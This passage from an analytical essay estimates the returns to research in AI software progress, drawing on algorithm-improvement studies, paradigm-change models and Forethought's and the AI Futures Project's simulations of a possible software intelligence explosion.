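- After 1,000 paradigms, or a million draws, the best scale is typically about 1,000 and the frontier about 6,900.
- After 2,000 paradigms, or two million draws, both have doubled.

Overall r therefore stays at 1, even though returns fall steeply within every paradigm. This agrees with Gabaix's rule that the product of two independent quantities has the tail index of the one with the thicker tail. Here paradigms have the thicker tail, so long-run returns depend on that tail and hardly at all on the tail of ordinary ideas.

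A single field would progress through long plateaus and occasional large jumps. Among the second thousand paradigms, for example, we should expect only about 0.7 to have a larger scale than all earlier ones. Returns would look constant only over many doublings of the number of paradigms, or when averaged over many fields.

Researchers could also divide their effort better, by spending half on brief trials of new paradigms and half on refining the best one. The two returns would then add up, because a better scale multiplies the gains from refinement. After a million draws in total, r would be about 1.08, with refinement contributing 0.08.

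Whether to explore new paradigms or refine existing ones depends on how far the search has gone. After 1,000 paradigms with 1,000 draws each, another million draws of either kind would roughly double the frontier. After 100 paradigms, exploring would double it with about 100,000 draws, a tenth of what refinement needs. After 10,000 paradigms, exploring would need ten million, so refinement would take fewer draws until its returns had fallen further.

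Overall returns can stay constant only if more research also leads to more paradigms. If a new paradigm arrived every twenty years no matter how hard researchers worked, a sudden tenfold increase in effort would only add refinements to existing paradigms, with diminishing returns. It might be hard to tell from past data whether more research leads to more paradigms or they arrive on a fixed schedule, because research effort and the number of paradigms would have grown over time in both cases.

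The tail of paradigms is also much harder to measure than the tail of ideas, because there are so few paradigms. The standard error of an estimated tail index is roughly the estimate divided by the square root of the number of observations. With four paradigms, an estimated index of 1 would have a standard error of about 0.5. Even the range within one standard error, 0.5 to 1.5, would allow an r anywhere from 0.67 to 2.

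## Have changes of paradigm in AI changed the returns to research?

Nobody has measured r in AI both before and after a change of paradigm, so the evidence is indirect. Some of it comes from older parts of computer science, which have many more cases to compare.

### How widely progress varies

*How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?* (Sherry and Thompson, 2021) uses 57 textbooks and more than 1,100 research papers to trace 113 families of algorithms. Each family solves one problem, such as sorting a list. A new algorithm counts as an improvement if it needs fewer steps in the worst case on large problems. Just under half of the families made little or no progress, while 14% improved by more than 1,000% a year. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) uses a lower cutoff and puts about a quarter of the families in the fastest group, where efficiency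 doubled in less than a year on average.

Forethought uses these figures as a rough guide to how quickly AI software might improve under a very different paradigm. If research on every family grew by 7% a year (doubling every ten years), as the number of American programmers has, r would be above 10 for the fastest quarter and close to zero for the slowest half. A new paradigm that resembled a randomly chosen family would have an almost even chance of halting progress. But developers would presumably try several and keep one that improved. If three new paradigms each had an even chance of stagnating, independently of the others, all three would stagnate only one time in eight.

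The spread in r is probably smaller than this suggests, because we don't know how much research each family received. Sherry and Thompson note that the stagnant families may have attracted little attention, or may already have reached the mathematical optimum. Families also group algorithms by the problem they solve, not by their approach. The family for comparison sorting contains 18 algorithms, some of which work in different ways. The figures are therefore better evidence of which problems allow improvement than of what happens when researchers approach the same problem differently. They also exclude approximate methods, which include most of modern AI.

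Many of the fastest-improving algorithm families have high average rates because of one or two large improvements. The average family had only 1.44 improvements after its first algorithm. For optimal binary search trees, a way of arranging data for quick lookup, the obvious method takes exponential time. In 1971, Donald Knuth found a method that takes cubic time, and in the same year Hu and Tucker found a faster one. Nobody had found a faster exact method by 2021. Averaging such a large improvement over several decades gives a high annual rate, but that rate is little help in estimating the returns to further research.

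Progress also slowed overall. Researchers improved 34% of the known families in the 1970s and a smaller share in later decades. Perhaps they had used up the easy ideas, as in Kortum's model, but Sherry and Thompson suggest that approximate algorithms may also have drawn researchers away. In that case, part of the apparent decline in returns came from researchers moving to another paradigm.

Measured progress depends heavily on the size of the problem. For example, better algorithms for finding the nearest neighbour of a data point reduce the computation by a factor of 15 with a hundred points and about 4 million with a hundred million points. The median family of algorithms improved by 6% a year for problems with a thousand items, 15% for a million and 28% for a billion. Dividing these rates by 7% gives an r of 0.9, 2.1 and 4. The same discoveries can therefore give an r above or below the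 threshold of 1, depending on the problem size used to measure them. If people's problems grow over time, the measured r can rise even though ideas have not become easier to find.

### The correction for fixed hardware

AI training runs have grown in the same way. Researchers with more hardware can try algorithms that only work at the new scale, where the easiest improvements have not yet been found. *Why Does Hardware Grow Like Algorithms?* describes a more general hypothesis that there are always decent ideas for better algorithms, but most are hard to explore on limited hardware. Hardware growth would then be an outside source of improvement in the field's distribution of ideas, much as international breeding centres were for national crop programmes. A software intelligence explosion would not have this source of improvement.

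Forethought corrects for this by multiplying r by 9/16, the ratio of two doubling times for efficiency in image recognition, which lowers r from 3 to 1.7. The 9-month doubling time comes from Epoch AI's vision data, which cover a period when researchers moved to ever larger scales. The 16-month doubling time comes from an OpenAI study, which found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, an influential image classifier from 2012, fell 44-fold by 2019. Applying the correction directly to the vision estimate of 1.4 would give an r of 0.8.

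The evidence for the exact size of this correction is weak. The two studies cover different years, and 16 months is well within Epoch AI's 95% interval of 4 to 25 months, so the difference could be due to chance.

The OpenAI study also held performance fixed rather than hardware. By 2019, matching AlexNet took a 44th of the original computation, so the study measured progress at smaller and smaller scales. If new algorithms help more at large scales, researchers with a large, fixed stock of hardware would make faster progress than the study measured, and the correction would be too severe.

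Language models are a counterexample to the slower rate. Cunningham and colleagues report that better algorithms cut the training time needed to match GPT-2 by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. Training efficiency therefore doubled about every 9 months, even with performance held fixed.

### Gains that grow with computing power

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested the dependence on scale experimentally. They wanted to explain an earlier estimate that the training efficiency of language models had risen 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. They trained small models with and without the main innovations of the period and found a combined gain of only 7.9-fold over an LSTM. If the individual gains had multiplied, the total would have been 21.7-fold. Even with published estimates for innovations they had not tested, they could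 account for a gain of less than 100-fold at small scales.

In comparisons at different scales, the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew from 7.9-fold at a fairly easy error target to 29-fold at a harder one, which takes more computation. Most later refinements of the Transformer saved about the same proportion of computation at every scale.

Extending these curves to the large training runs of 2023 gives a total gain of about 3,360-fold, which has three parts:

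| Change | Gain at the scale of 2023 | Does the gain grow with scale? |
|---|---|---|
| From the LSTM to an early Transformer | 352-fold | yes |
| A better balance between model size and training data | 3.7-fold | yes |
| All other innovations included | 2.6-fold | no |

The top two rows account for 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale. If research effort had doubled every year, the whole 3,360-fold gain would give an r of about 1.1, and the bottom row alone would give about 0.1. An r of 0.1 would be too low for a fixed stock of hardware, because researchers who discovered the Transformer with a large stock would still get its full benefit at that scale, though the benefit wouldn't keep growing afterwards.

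We can separate the two effects in the formula for r. Suppose the advantage of newer algorithms over a reference algorithm grows in proportion to C^s, where C is the computing power used for training and s measures how strongly the advantage depends on scale. Then:

measured r = (g_new + s × g_C) / g_R

Here g_new is the growth in efficiency from new ideas at a fixed scale, g_C is the growth of computing power, and g_R is the growth of research effort. If research effort doubles each year, and each year new ideas add half a doubling of efficiency and larger training runs add a full doubling, then the measured r is 1.5. Once computing power stops growing, g_C is zero and r falls to 0.5, even though the distribution of new ideas at that scale may not have changed.

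The middle term can be large even when nobody has a new idea. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of Transformers that share one design and differ only in computing power, which grows about fourfold a year. Their efficiency relative to an LSTM rises by 63% a year, but their advantage over a slightly simpler Transformer stays at twofold. A forecaster could therefore calculate a substantial r or an r of zero from the same models, depending on the baseline.

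The 3,360-fold figure is very uncertain because the 2023 training runs used tens of thousands of times more computation than the experiments. Changing the difference between the two designs' scaling rates by 25% in either direction gives a total anywhere from 485-fold to 35,860-fold, although the Transformer and the better balance still account for most of it. The study also ends in 2023 and does not test improvements in training data, which may matter a great deal.

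*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) found a similar split between innovations. Those that depend on computing power did nothing for a small model or made it slightly worse, while the others helped at every scale. A researcher with little hardware could therefore test an idea as important as the Transformer and reject it because it showed no benefit in a small model.

### Would fixed hardware end these gains?

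Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the pessimistic case with an extreme model:

capability = min(A, T) × T

T is the computing power for training, and A is the quality of the algorithms. Suppose T is fixed at 100. Raising A from 10 to 100 increases capability from 1,000 to 10,000, but raising A further to 1,000 adds nothing. Better algorithms would then not increase capability until developers had more hardware, so r for capability would drop to zero.

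They also give a reason for optimism. Developers may have found algorithms that favour large scales because they expected their hardware to grow. They had little reason to look for algorithms that make better use of a fixed amount of computing power. AI researchers with no prospect of new hardware would have a strong reason to look for them, as some academic laboratories already do.

The disagreement is about whether good algorithms for a fixed scale are rare or whether few people have looked for them. The nanoGPT speedrun somewhat supports the second view, since contestants made training 35 times as fast on the same eight chips. But much of that speedup came from techniques that researchers elsewhere had developed while hardware was growing. We don't know how much the contestants would have sped up training without those techniques.

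### Candidate breaks

Three changes in AI could plausibly have caused a break in r. Deep learning, which trains networks with many layers on large amounts of data, became the main approach to image recognition after 2012 and then spread to most of AI. The Transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017, processes all the words of a passage in parallel, whereas an LSTM processes them one at a time. Since 2024, developers have also used reinforcement learning to train reasoning models. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the switch to reasoning was equivalent to a tenfold increase in training computation, though it made models much more expensive to run.

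The most direct search for a break in the trend covers the period around the arrival of reasoning models. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) combined 1,324 test scores from 179 models into a single scale of capability and looked for the date at which the trend of the best models changed most. That date was April 2024. Capability rose by 0.35 units a year before it and by 0.69 units a year afterwards, which is 1.95 times as fast. METR's measurements of task length show a similar acceleration in 2024, when the doubling time fell from about seven months to four.

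It is unclear whether reasoning models caused this. The estimated break comes several months before they became common, although every model that set a new record after October 2024 was a reasoning model. When Ho and colleagues applied the method to simulated data with no acceleration, it still detected one 38% of the time on average. The 1.95 is also just below their threshold of 2 for declaring an acceleration.

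Even if progress did accelerate, that would not show that r had risen, because companies were also adding researchers and computing power, which can speed up progress without any change in r. Ho and colleagues estimated that algorithmic efficiency improved about sixfold a year, with a range from no improvement to 50-fold. If we divide the growth rates in that range by the recent growth rate of staff at leading AI companies, about 2.4-fold a year, r could be anything from 0 to 4.5.

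### Telling a jump from a lasting change

A paradigm with a better scale but the same tail speeds up research for a while, whereas one with a thicker tail changes r for good. In the Jones law of motion, a better scale raises the constant δ, and a thicker tail lowers the exponent b. Cunningham and colleagues derive how the growth rate of efficiency, g_A, responds:

growth rate of g_A = λ × g_R − b × g_A

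The usual estimate of r, g_A divided by g_R, is correct only once g_A has stopped changing, which can take years after a change of paradigm.

The table shows the values of r that a forecaster would calculate from current growth rates under two hypothetical paradigms. Before the change of paradigm, r is 1 and research effort grows 2.4-fold a year. One paradigm doubles δ, so r stays at 1 in the long run. The other halves b with no initial jump in the pace of progress, so r eventually reaches 2.

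| Years since the change | Temporary jump, λ = 1 | Lasting change, λ = 1 | Temporary jump, λ = 0.4 | Lasting change, λ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1.27 | 1.41 | 1.55 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 1.10 | 1.70 | 1.34 | 1.33 |
| 4 | 1.02 | 1.94 | 1.14 | 1.60 |

Without duplication (λ = 1), the two paradigms give clearly different figures after two years. With a λ of 0.4, close to the estimate for Stockfish, the figures are almost the same then, and we can tell the paradigms apart only by the direction of change. We need several estimates after the break to see that direction. Ho and colleagues fitted one straight line to everything after April 2024, which gives the average pace but cannot show whether the acceleration was fading.

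The estimates also have to be precise. If each measurement of efficiency is typically off by 50%, an r calculated from one year's growth will be off by about 0.7, which is more than the gap of 0.46 between the last two columns after four years. With errors of 10%, r would be off by about 0.16, and the gap would be detectable.

Developers could produce such data by training models at several fixed scales with methods from different years. Improvements at one scale would show the effect of new ideas, and differences in improvement between scales would show how much of the gain depended on hardware. For reasoning models, developers would also have to count the compute used to run the model, since much of the improvement comes from longer answers.

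We would also need better figures for research effort. Cunningham and colleagues ask AI companies to publish their spending on researchers, experiments and the AI systems that assist with research. They report that there are almost no data on spending on these AI systems. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. A forecaster who counted only human staff would miss this growth and could mistake its effect for a rise in r.

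The existing series have different limitations. The vision data begin in 2012, so they can't be used to compare deep learning with the period before it. The 2012–2023 series for language models includes the arrival of the Transformer but ends before reasoning models, and its growth rate depends on which algorithm is used as the reference. For models released since 2024, outsiders have only uncertain estimates of training compute.

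Joining several series could create a false break. Cunningham and colleagues list an older estimate of threefold annual progress, which covers only the initial training of language models, and a newer one of tenfold, which covers all software improvements. With staff growing 2.4-fold a year, a forecaster who switched estimates would see r rise from 1.3 to 2.7, even if the returns to research had stayed the same.

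## How do forecasts of AI progress change if returns do not stay constant?

Letting r vary greatly changes a forecast of the next eighty doublings of software, though it makes little difference over the first few. Forethought's August 2025 simulation shows both effects, because it combines the usual equation for constant returns with a simple assumption about how returns decline.

### How the simulation works

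The simulation begins when an AI company replaces each of its researchers with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. Computing power stays fixed from then on, so research effort rises only as software improves. The Jones law of motion then determines how long each doubling of software takes compared with the one before:

1. The growth rate of software is proportional to A^(p − b), where p takes the place of the duplication parameter λ.
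2. Doubling A therefore multiplies the doubling time by 2^(b − p).
3. Since r = p/b, this factor equals 2^(p(1/r − 1)).

p is smaller than λ because researchers also need computing power for experiments. Forethought sets λ at 0.6 and attributes half of software progress to researchers' thinking, so p is 0.3. Forethought knows of no good evidence for this value of λ.

| r | Length of each doubling, compared with the last | Length after ten doublings, compared with the first |
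|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.149 | 4.0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.2 | 0.966 | 0.71 |
| 2.4 | 0.886 | 0.30 |

Whether progress accelerates depends only on r, while p determines how strongly.

The starting pace of software progress depends on how much the new AI researchers speed it up. Having 30 times as many researchers multiplies the pace by 30^0.3, or 2.8. Thinking 30 times as fast multiplies it by 30^0.5, or 5.5, because a faster researcher doesn't duplicate anyone's work. Together these give a 15-fold speed-up. Surveys of human AI researchers gave estimates between 10-fold and 28-fold. Forethought chose a lower median of eight, partly because earlier AI systems would already have found many of the easy improvements. It estimated that software had been doubling about every three months, so at eight times that pace the first doubling takes about 11 days.

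Forethought also adds a ceiling, where progress stops. Returns fall by the same amount with each doubling, as in the last adjustment to its estimate of r, and reach zero at the ceiling. To place the ceiling, Forethought assumes that training the first such AI system takes about ten thousand times as much computation as a human brain performs in 30 years of learning. It then guesses how far better data and better learning algorithms could improve on the brain. The total room for improvement is between six and 16 factors of ten, equivalent to six to 16 years of AI progress at recent rates. Forethought calls this a massive remaining uncertainty.

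### The results

Forethought ran the simulation many times with randomly chosen values for the initial speed-up (2 to 32), r (0.4 to 3.6), p (0.15 to 0.6) and the distance to the ceiling. The table shows the share of runs in which a given amount of progress happened within a short period.

| Progress at recent rates | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| Three years or more | 57% | 41% |
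| Ten years or more | 18% | 12% |

Forethought rounds the one-year figures to 60% and 20%, and advises against trusting more than one significant figure. Accounting for the time needed to train each new generation of AI changed none of the four percentages by more than two percentage points.

A "year of progress" here includes the effect of growing computing power, which Forethought credits with half of recent progress. Matching one such year through software alone would take two years' worth of software progress, or eight doublings. Three years of progress would take 24 doublings, and ten years would take 80.

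These units allow a simple check of how much the results depend on r. If r were exactly 1 in every run, with no ceiling, software would keep its initial pace, so an eightfold speed-up would produce four years of progress per year. Three years of progress in one year would require a sixfold speed-up, and ten years would require a 20-fold one. With Forethought's range for the speed-up, 60% of runs would reach at least sixfold and 17% at least 20-fold, almost exactly the published results.

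The agreement is partly a coincidence, because r makes a large difference to individual runs. With an eightfold speed-up and a constant r of 0.6, the first year brings only 1.6 years of progress. With a constant r of 2.4, software gains 11 years of progress, the median distance to the ceiling, in 3.3 months. Across all runs, the effects of r values above and below the threshold roughly cancel out, so we can't take the 57% as evidence about the returns to research.

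Accelerating returns also add little in the median case. With Forethought's median estimate of 1.2, which it reached after adjusting data from computer vision, the doubling time falls from about 11 days to about nine, then starts to rise after less than five months. The first year brings 4.4 years of progress, compared with four years at a constant pace.

### The tail that the ceiling implies

Forethought chose a steady decline in r as a convenient way to stop progress at the ceiling. In a search model, this choice implies a particular distribution of ideas.

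Let s be the natural logarithm of software, counted from the start of the run, and L the value of s at the ceiling. If r₀ is the initial value of r, then:

1. r = r₀(1 − s/L), by Forethought's assumption.
2. The tail elasticity is η = p/r, so η = p/(r₀(1 − s/L)).
3. The elasticity is also the rate at which the logarithm of the tail function falls as s rises. Adding up these falls from the start of the run gives T = (1 − s/L)^(pL/r₀).

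(Forethought's doubling-time rule leaves out one effect, which is that records also get smaller as the tail thins. Matching the rule exactly would lower the exponent in the third line by one, a small change at the median settings.)

As the ceiling moves further away, T approaches e^(−ps/r₀), a Pareto tail with index p/r₀, which is 0.25 at the median settings. Constant returns are thus the special case with no ceiling.

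Researchers who estimated the tail from the first 15 doublings could easily miss the ceiling, because the tails with and without one are hard to tell apart at first. With the ceiling at its median distance of 88 doublings, one idea in 17 beats a frontier that has doubled 15 times, compared with one in 13 without a ceiling. The gap then widens. After 44 doublings, the figures are one in 39,000 with the ceiling and one in 2,048 without it, and after 80 they are about one in eight quadrillion and one in a million.

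Both tails also start out very thick. At an index of 0.25, half of all records would improve software at least 16-fold. Jumps that large seem unlikely, so the progress more likely comes from many smaller gains that multiply.

### How soon r reaches 1

Because r equals p/η, it falls from 1.2 to 1 when the tail elasticity rises by 20%. How much progress that takes depends on the tail:

| Tail of idea quality | When r reaches 1 | Doublings of software before then |
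|---|---|---|
| Pareto with no limit | never | – |
| Pareto cut off at the ceiling | when software is within a factor of about 1,300 of the ceiling | 78 |
| Forethought's assumption | after one sixth of the distance to the ceiling, on a log scale | 15 |
| Lognormal | when the log of quality, measured from the median idea, has risen by about 20% | about 20 |
| Exponential | when quality has risen by 20% | 0.3 |

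The second and third rows have the same ceiling, 88 doublings away. A Pareto tail that stops at the ceiling keeps r close to 1.2 for most of those doublings, whereas Forethought's assumption lowers r from the first one. Knowing the physical limits of software would therefore not be enough to forecast when acceleration ends. Forethought acknowledges that returns might instead worsen sharply long before the limits, or hold up until software gets close to them.

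The lognormal figure assumes that the frontier starts 100 doublings above the median idea, which is about the gap needed for an r of 1.2 after 40,000 draws at the median settings. With a narrower gap, r would reach 1 sooner. The exponential row is only for comparison, since an exponential tail could not produce an r of 1.2 at these settings beyond the first draw or two.

Under Forethought's assumption, a higher starting value for returns delays the point at which progress stops accelerating. With a starting value of 2.4, progress accelerates for 58% of the distance to the ceiling. An error in the starting value can therefore offset an error in the rate of decline.

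### A new paradigm partway through

Forethought's simulation does not model paradigm changes. AI researchers could discover a new source of progress, or the current paradigm could stop producing gains soon after AI takes over the research. Forethought says the simulation underestimates the chance of extreme outcomes in both directions because it omits these possibilities.

Changing r during a run shows how much this matters. Every run in the table starts with an eightfold speed-up, an r of 1.2 and a ceiling 88 doublings away, and has a p of 0.3. The changes happen after 16 doublings, or two years' worth of progress, which takes about five months.

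| Path of r | Months to reach three years of progress | Years of progress in the first 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| Constant until the ceiling | 6.2 | 11 (ceiling reached after 10.5 months) |
| Steady fall, as Forethought assumes | 7.3 | 4.4 |
| Steady fall, but r halves after 16 doublings | 10.8 | 3.1 |
| Steady fall, but r doubles after 16 doublings | 6.6 | 9.7 |
| Steady fall, but the pace doubles after 16 doublings and r does not change | 6.2 | 5.5 |
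| Steady fall, but r returns to 1.2 every 16 doublings and the ceiling moves up | 7.0 | 6.3 |

Three years of progress takes between six and 11 months on every path, so even large errors in r don't change a forecast of that milestone much. Total progress over the year differs more, by over a factor of three. The paths in the top two rows start with the same r and have the same software ceiling, and they complete their first 16 doublings within about ten days of each other. Yet one reaches 11 years of progress by the end of the year and the other reaches 4.4. On the path where r falls steadily, the tenth year's worth of progress would take more than a million years, because r gets so close to zero.

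The fifth row shows a paradigm with a better scale but an equally thick tail. It reaches three years of progress slightly sooner than the paradigm that doubles r, but by the end of the year it has produced little more than half as much.

Halving r reduces the forecast by 1.3 years of progress, while doubling it adds 5.3. If the two were equally likely, the average forecast would be 6.4 years, compared with 4.4 if r doesn't change. At these settings, ignoring paradigm changes therefore lowers the average forecast and leaves out the extremes. The imbalance would be smaller with a nearer ceiling, which would limit how much progress a doubled r could add.

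In the last row, a new paradigm arrives after every two years' worth of progress. Returns decline within each paradigm, but progress accelerates over the full run and passes ten years' worth after about 15 months. This requires AI systems to find paradigms faster as software improves. If paradigms arrived every few calendar years, the run would look like the second row, because the acceleration would end before the next paradigm arrived.

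A slow start can also be misleading. Suppose r is 0.6 at first. After eight doublings, which take about five months, the doubling time has risen from 11 days to 35, and three years of progress would take more than five and a half years. If a new paradigm then raises r to 2.4 and keeps it there, software reaches the same ceiling about ten months later. An observer at five months would have had good reason to conclude that the acceleration had failed.

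For still larger changes, r may be the wrong quantity to vary. Forethought thinks that 30 years of progress in one year would require either efficiency to improve by another 30 factors of ten or a new paradigm that allows massive progress without large efficiency gains. It considers the new paradigm more likely, and a model that tracks only efficiency would not capture it.

### How other forecasters treat returns

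The *AI Futures Model* (2025) from the AI Futures Project, which also published the scenario *AI 2027*, forecasts when AI will automate coding and then the rest of AI research. As Tadepalli notes, it uses a Jones-style growth model of research. Ideas get harder to find at a constant rate, but AI systems also gain *research taste*, the ability to choose promising directions and learn more from each experiment. With computing power and coding ability held fixed, progress accelerates only if taste improves fast enough to offset the growing difficulty.

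In a search model, taste is the ability to predict which ideas will work, so r stays constant only if taste improves steadily as research accumulates. The AI Futures Project estimates this improvement from how quickly AI systems have moved through the human range on various measures. Their past speed within that range is weak evidence about how taste would improve beyond the best humans, where the group expects most of the acceleration.

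The group reports how long each doubling of AI's contribution to the speed of research takes compared with the one before. In the median case, each doubling takes 20% longer than the last. In 38% of simulations, successive doublings get faster. If research effort rises in proportion to AI's contribution, the ratio between successive doubling times is 2^(1/r − 1), so the median case corresponds to an r of about 0.8. In the group's earlier *AI 2027* model, each doubling took about 0.7 times as long as the last, which corresponds to an r of about 2.1.

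The two forecasts differ less than their medians suggest, although the new median is below the threshold and Forethought's is above it. The AI Futures Project lets computing power grow, so progress need not nearly stop when r is below 1. Its model also has a ceiling, at which AI approaches the limits of intelligence. The group omits this ceiling when it calculates the ratios because it thinks the ceiling usually has little effect before AI far surpasses the best humans.

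The treatment of returns can matter a lot even before full automation. The group's earlier *AI 2027* model for the arrival of superhuman coders did not properly account for diminishing returns. In that model, if AI permanently doubled the pace of research, software efficiency would grow twice as fast forever, which is the Jones law with b = 0. With any positive b, the growth rate would jump and then drift back towards its old value, unless research effort kept growing faster. Correcting this and lowering the estimates of how much early AI systems help moved the median forecast about two years later.

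METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) presents a smaller model that also uses the Jones law with a fixed b. In the model, humans work only on the tasks that AI can't do, so automating 90% of tasks puts ten times as many people on each remaining task. Its author spent about 15 hours on the model and warns that some assumptions may change.

Constant returns matter most for Tadepalli's result, because Tadepalli counts acceleration as a software intelligence explosion only if it continues as technology improves without limit. If returns always fell below 1 eventually, as Forethought assumes, none of Tadepalli's random draws would meet this condition, instead of 49%, even if progress had accelerated for years first. The 49% is therefore an estimate of the chance that current returns are high enough for acceleration, not of how long the acceleration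 would last.

None of these models includes random changes of paradigm. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project has raised the possibility of giving new paradigms a certain chance per year of changing the trend in the length of tasks that AI can complete. During an acceleration, it would matter whether that chance applied to each calendar year or to each year's worth of progress. If the chance were 10%, the probability of a new paradigm in the first calendar year of Forethought's median run would be 10% under the first method and 37% under the second. Kokotajlo expects new paradigms to follow soon after AI dramatically speeds up research, which fits the second method better.
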